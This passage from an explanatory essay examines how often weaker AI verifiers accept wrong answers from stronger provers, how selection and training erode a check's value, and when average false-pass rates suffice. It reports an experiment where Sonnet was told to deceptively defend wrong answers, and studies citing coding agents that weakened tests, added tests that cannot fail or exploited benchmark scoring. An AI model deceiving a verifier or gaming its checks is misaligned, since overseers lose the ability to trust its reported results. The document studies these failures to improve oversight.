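They used two sets of difficult questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The other set consists of 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection at the edge of expert knowledge. Zhang and colleagues later separated the results by whether the prover's first answer was right:

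| Questions | Prover and verifier | False answers accepted | True answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
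| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA, acceptance by Haiku or GPT-5.4-mini was useful evidence that an answer was correct. The Gemini prover made too few mistakes for a reliable estimate of the false-pass rate. The first row is also less certain than it looks, because 93.5% of its accepted answers were correct, while Sedoc and colleagues reported 84.2% for the same two models.

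On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted a larger share of false answers than of true ones. The difference in accuracy between accepted and other answers could be due to chance, but acceptance clearly did not help to identify right answers. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess. The stronger pair still separated right answers from wrong ones, although its verifier accepted more than a third of the wrong ones.

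Zhang and colleagues also tested deliberate deception by giving Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA question and telling it to defend a wrong one. Haiku, which was not told of the deception, accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

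Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes and a smaller share of the deliberately wrong answers. The sample of honest mistakes is small, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Sonnet made honest mistakes on questions that were hard for it, and many of those were probably hard for Haiku too, while the deceptive answers covered every question, including easy ones. Each rate measures how often wrong answers passed under one set of instructions, not under the best strategy available to a prover, so Zhang and colleagues do not use the rates to estimate a soundness error.

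Each condition had only one run per question, so the results can't show whether about 15% of Sonnet's mistakes would always pass or whether each would pass about 15% of the time. Repeating the check would be useless in the first case but very effective in the second. Researchers could test this by running the verifier several times on the same false answers. If the share that passes two runs is well above the square of the share that passes a single run, some answers are consistently harder to catch.

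A different kind of check may help more than repeating the same one. Sedoc and colleagues also asked Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and noted when all eight answers agreed. In a version of the conversation where Haiku had to make at least one challenge, it accepted 13 wrong answers, but Sonnet's eight answers had disagreed on nine of those questions. Of the 107 answers that passed both checks, 96.3% were right and four were wrong.

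### Choosing answers because they pass

A false-pass rate is measured on a particular sample of answers. If people then train a model to pass the check, or keep only the answers that pass, the remaining false answers no longer resemble that sample.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right and always pass, and the wrong ones have the blind spot from the first example. Suppose also that each round of training makes the model produce answers in the same proportions as those that passed the previous check. Real training is more complicated, but this shows the effect of selection on its own:

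| Rounds of selection | Wrong answers, as a share of all answers | Wrong answers that pass the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 28% |
| 1 | 22% | 49% |
| 2 | 12% | 79% |
| 3 | 9.7% | 95% |

Training reduces the share of wrong answers from 50% to under 10%, but it can't reduce it below about 9%, because wrong answers in the blind spot pass as reliably as right ones. The check also becomes almost useless for detecting the errors that remain. After three rounds, someone who still relied on the original 28% pass rate for wrong answers would expect 2.9% of passing answers to be wrong, but the true figure would be 9.2%.

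This effect can occur without any intention to deceive. Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary testing may have a similar effect on programs written by people, by removing faults unique to one program and leaving the subtle ones that many programmers share. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines the trade-off mathematically. Debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs' remaining failures more alike.

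Coding agents can also select for passing results while they work. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, they now write tests and use the results to revise their repairs, which makes it harder to separate these tests from an independent final check. An agent that revises its code until a test passes has already used that test to choose its answer. Retrying many times and keeping a successful run has the same effect. Sedoc and colleagues warn that restarting their conversation until the verifier accepts would make its verdict too optimistic.

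Some agents go further and change the check. *TensorBench* (2026) used two language models to review 1,393 attempts at programming tasks, and found agents that submitted empty repairs, weakened existing tests or added tests that could not fail. This mattered most for Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1, so their pass rates of 22.1% and 31.7% are only loose upper limits on how many tasks they completed. The review *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an audit of 15 agent benchmarks. On one benchmark, the audit found leaked information or exploitation of the scoring in 67% of the runs it examined. According to the review, such figures do not estimate how common the problem is across benchmarks. Both sources show that agents can exploit weak checks, but neither compares the same model before and after training, so they do not show how much training increases this.

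One precaution is to keep some checks out of training and hidden from the agent, and to measure the false-pass rate again after any selection. These held-out checks must also differ in kind from the others, or they will miss the same errors.

### When an average is enough

A worst-case bound is arguably too pessimistic for answers that weren't chosen to exploit flaws in the check. Almost every practical test suite has a soundness error of 1, because someone could write a program that fails only on inputs the suite omits. Soundness error therefore can't distinguish a good suite from a bad one, but a false-pass rate can. A similar argument supports using average-case bounds for primality tests.

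The objection is right when new false answers come from the same source as the measured ones and nobody has selected them for passing. For example, a company might check a fixed model's answers to a steady stream of similar tasks and want to know how many wrong answers will pass in the long run. If it measures the rate on a random sample whose errors it has identified by a better method, it can use ordinary statistics to bound the average error. It doesn't need to prove anything about answers its model would never produce. But the average gives no guarantee for any particular answer, which may lie in a blind spot.

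These conditions can fail even when the model is honest. Sonnet and Haiku used the same procedure on both sets of questions, and the main experiments included no instruction to deceive, but Haiku's false-pass rate rose from 15% on GPQA to 32% on Humanity's Last Exam. Iyengar's comparison of 17 models showed that changing the model can also change the rate.

The sample must also be large enough for the risk in question. If none of 300 random false answers passes, the true pass rate is probably below about 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce that result only 5% of the time. Supporting a claimed rate of three in a million in the same way takes about a million false answers with no passes. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very low failure rates such software needs, experiments cannot justify the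 assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

Anyone who plans to use several checks should therefore run them all on the same answers and measure how many wrong answers pass every check, instead of measuring one check's pass rate and multiplying. In the example at the start of this discussion, about 30 of 300 wrong programs would pass all ten checks, whereas multiplying would give almost none.
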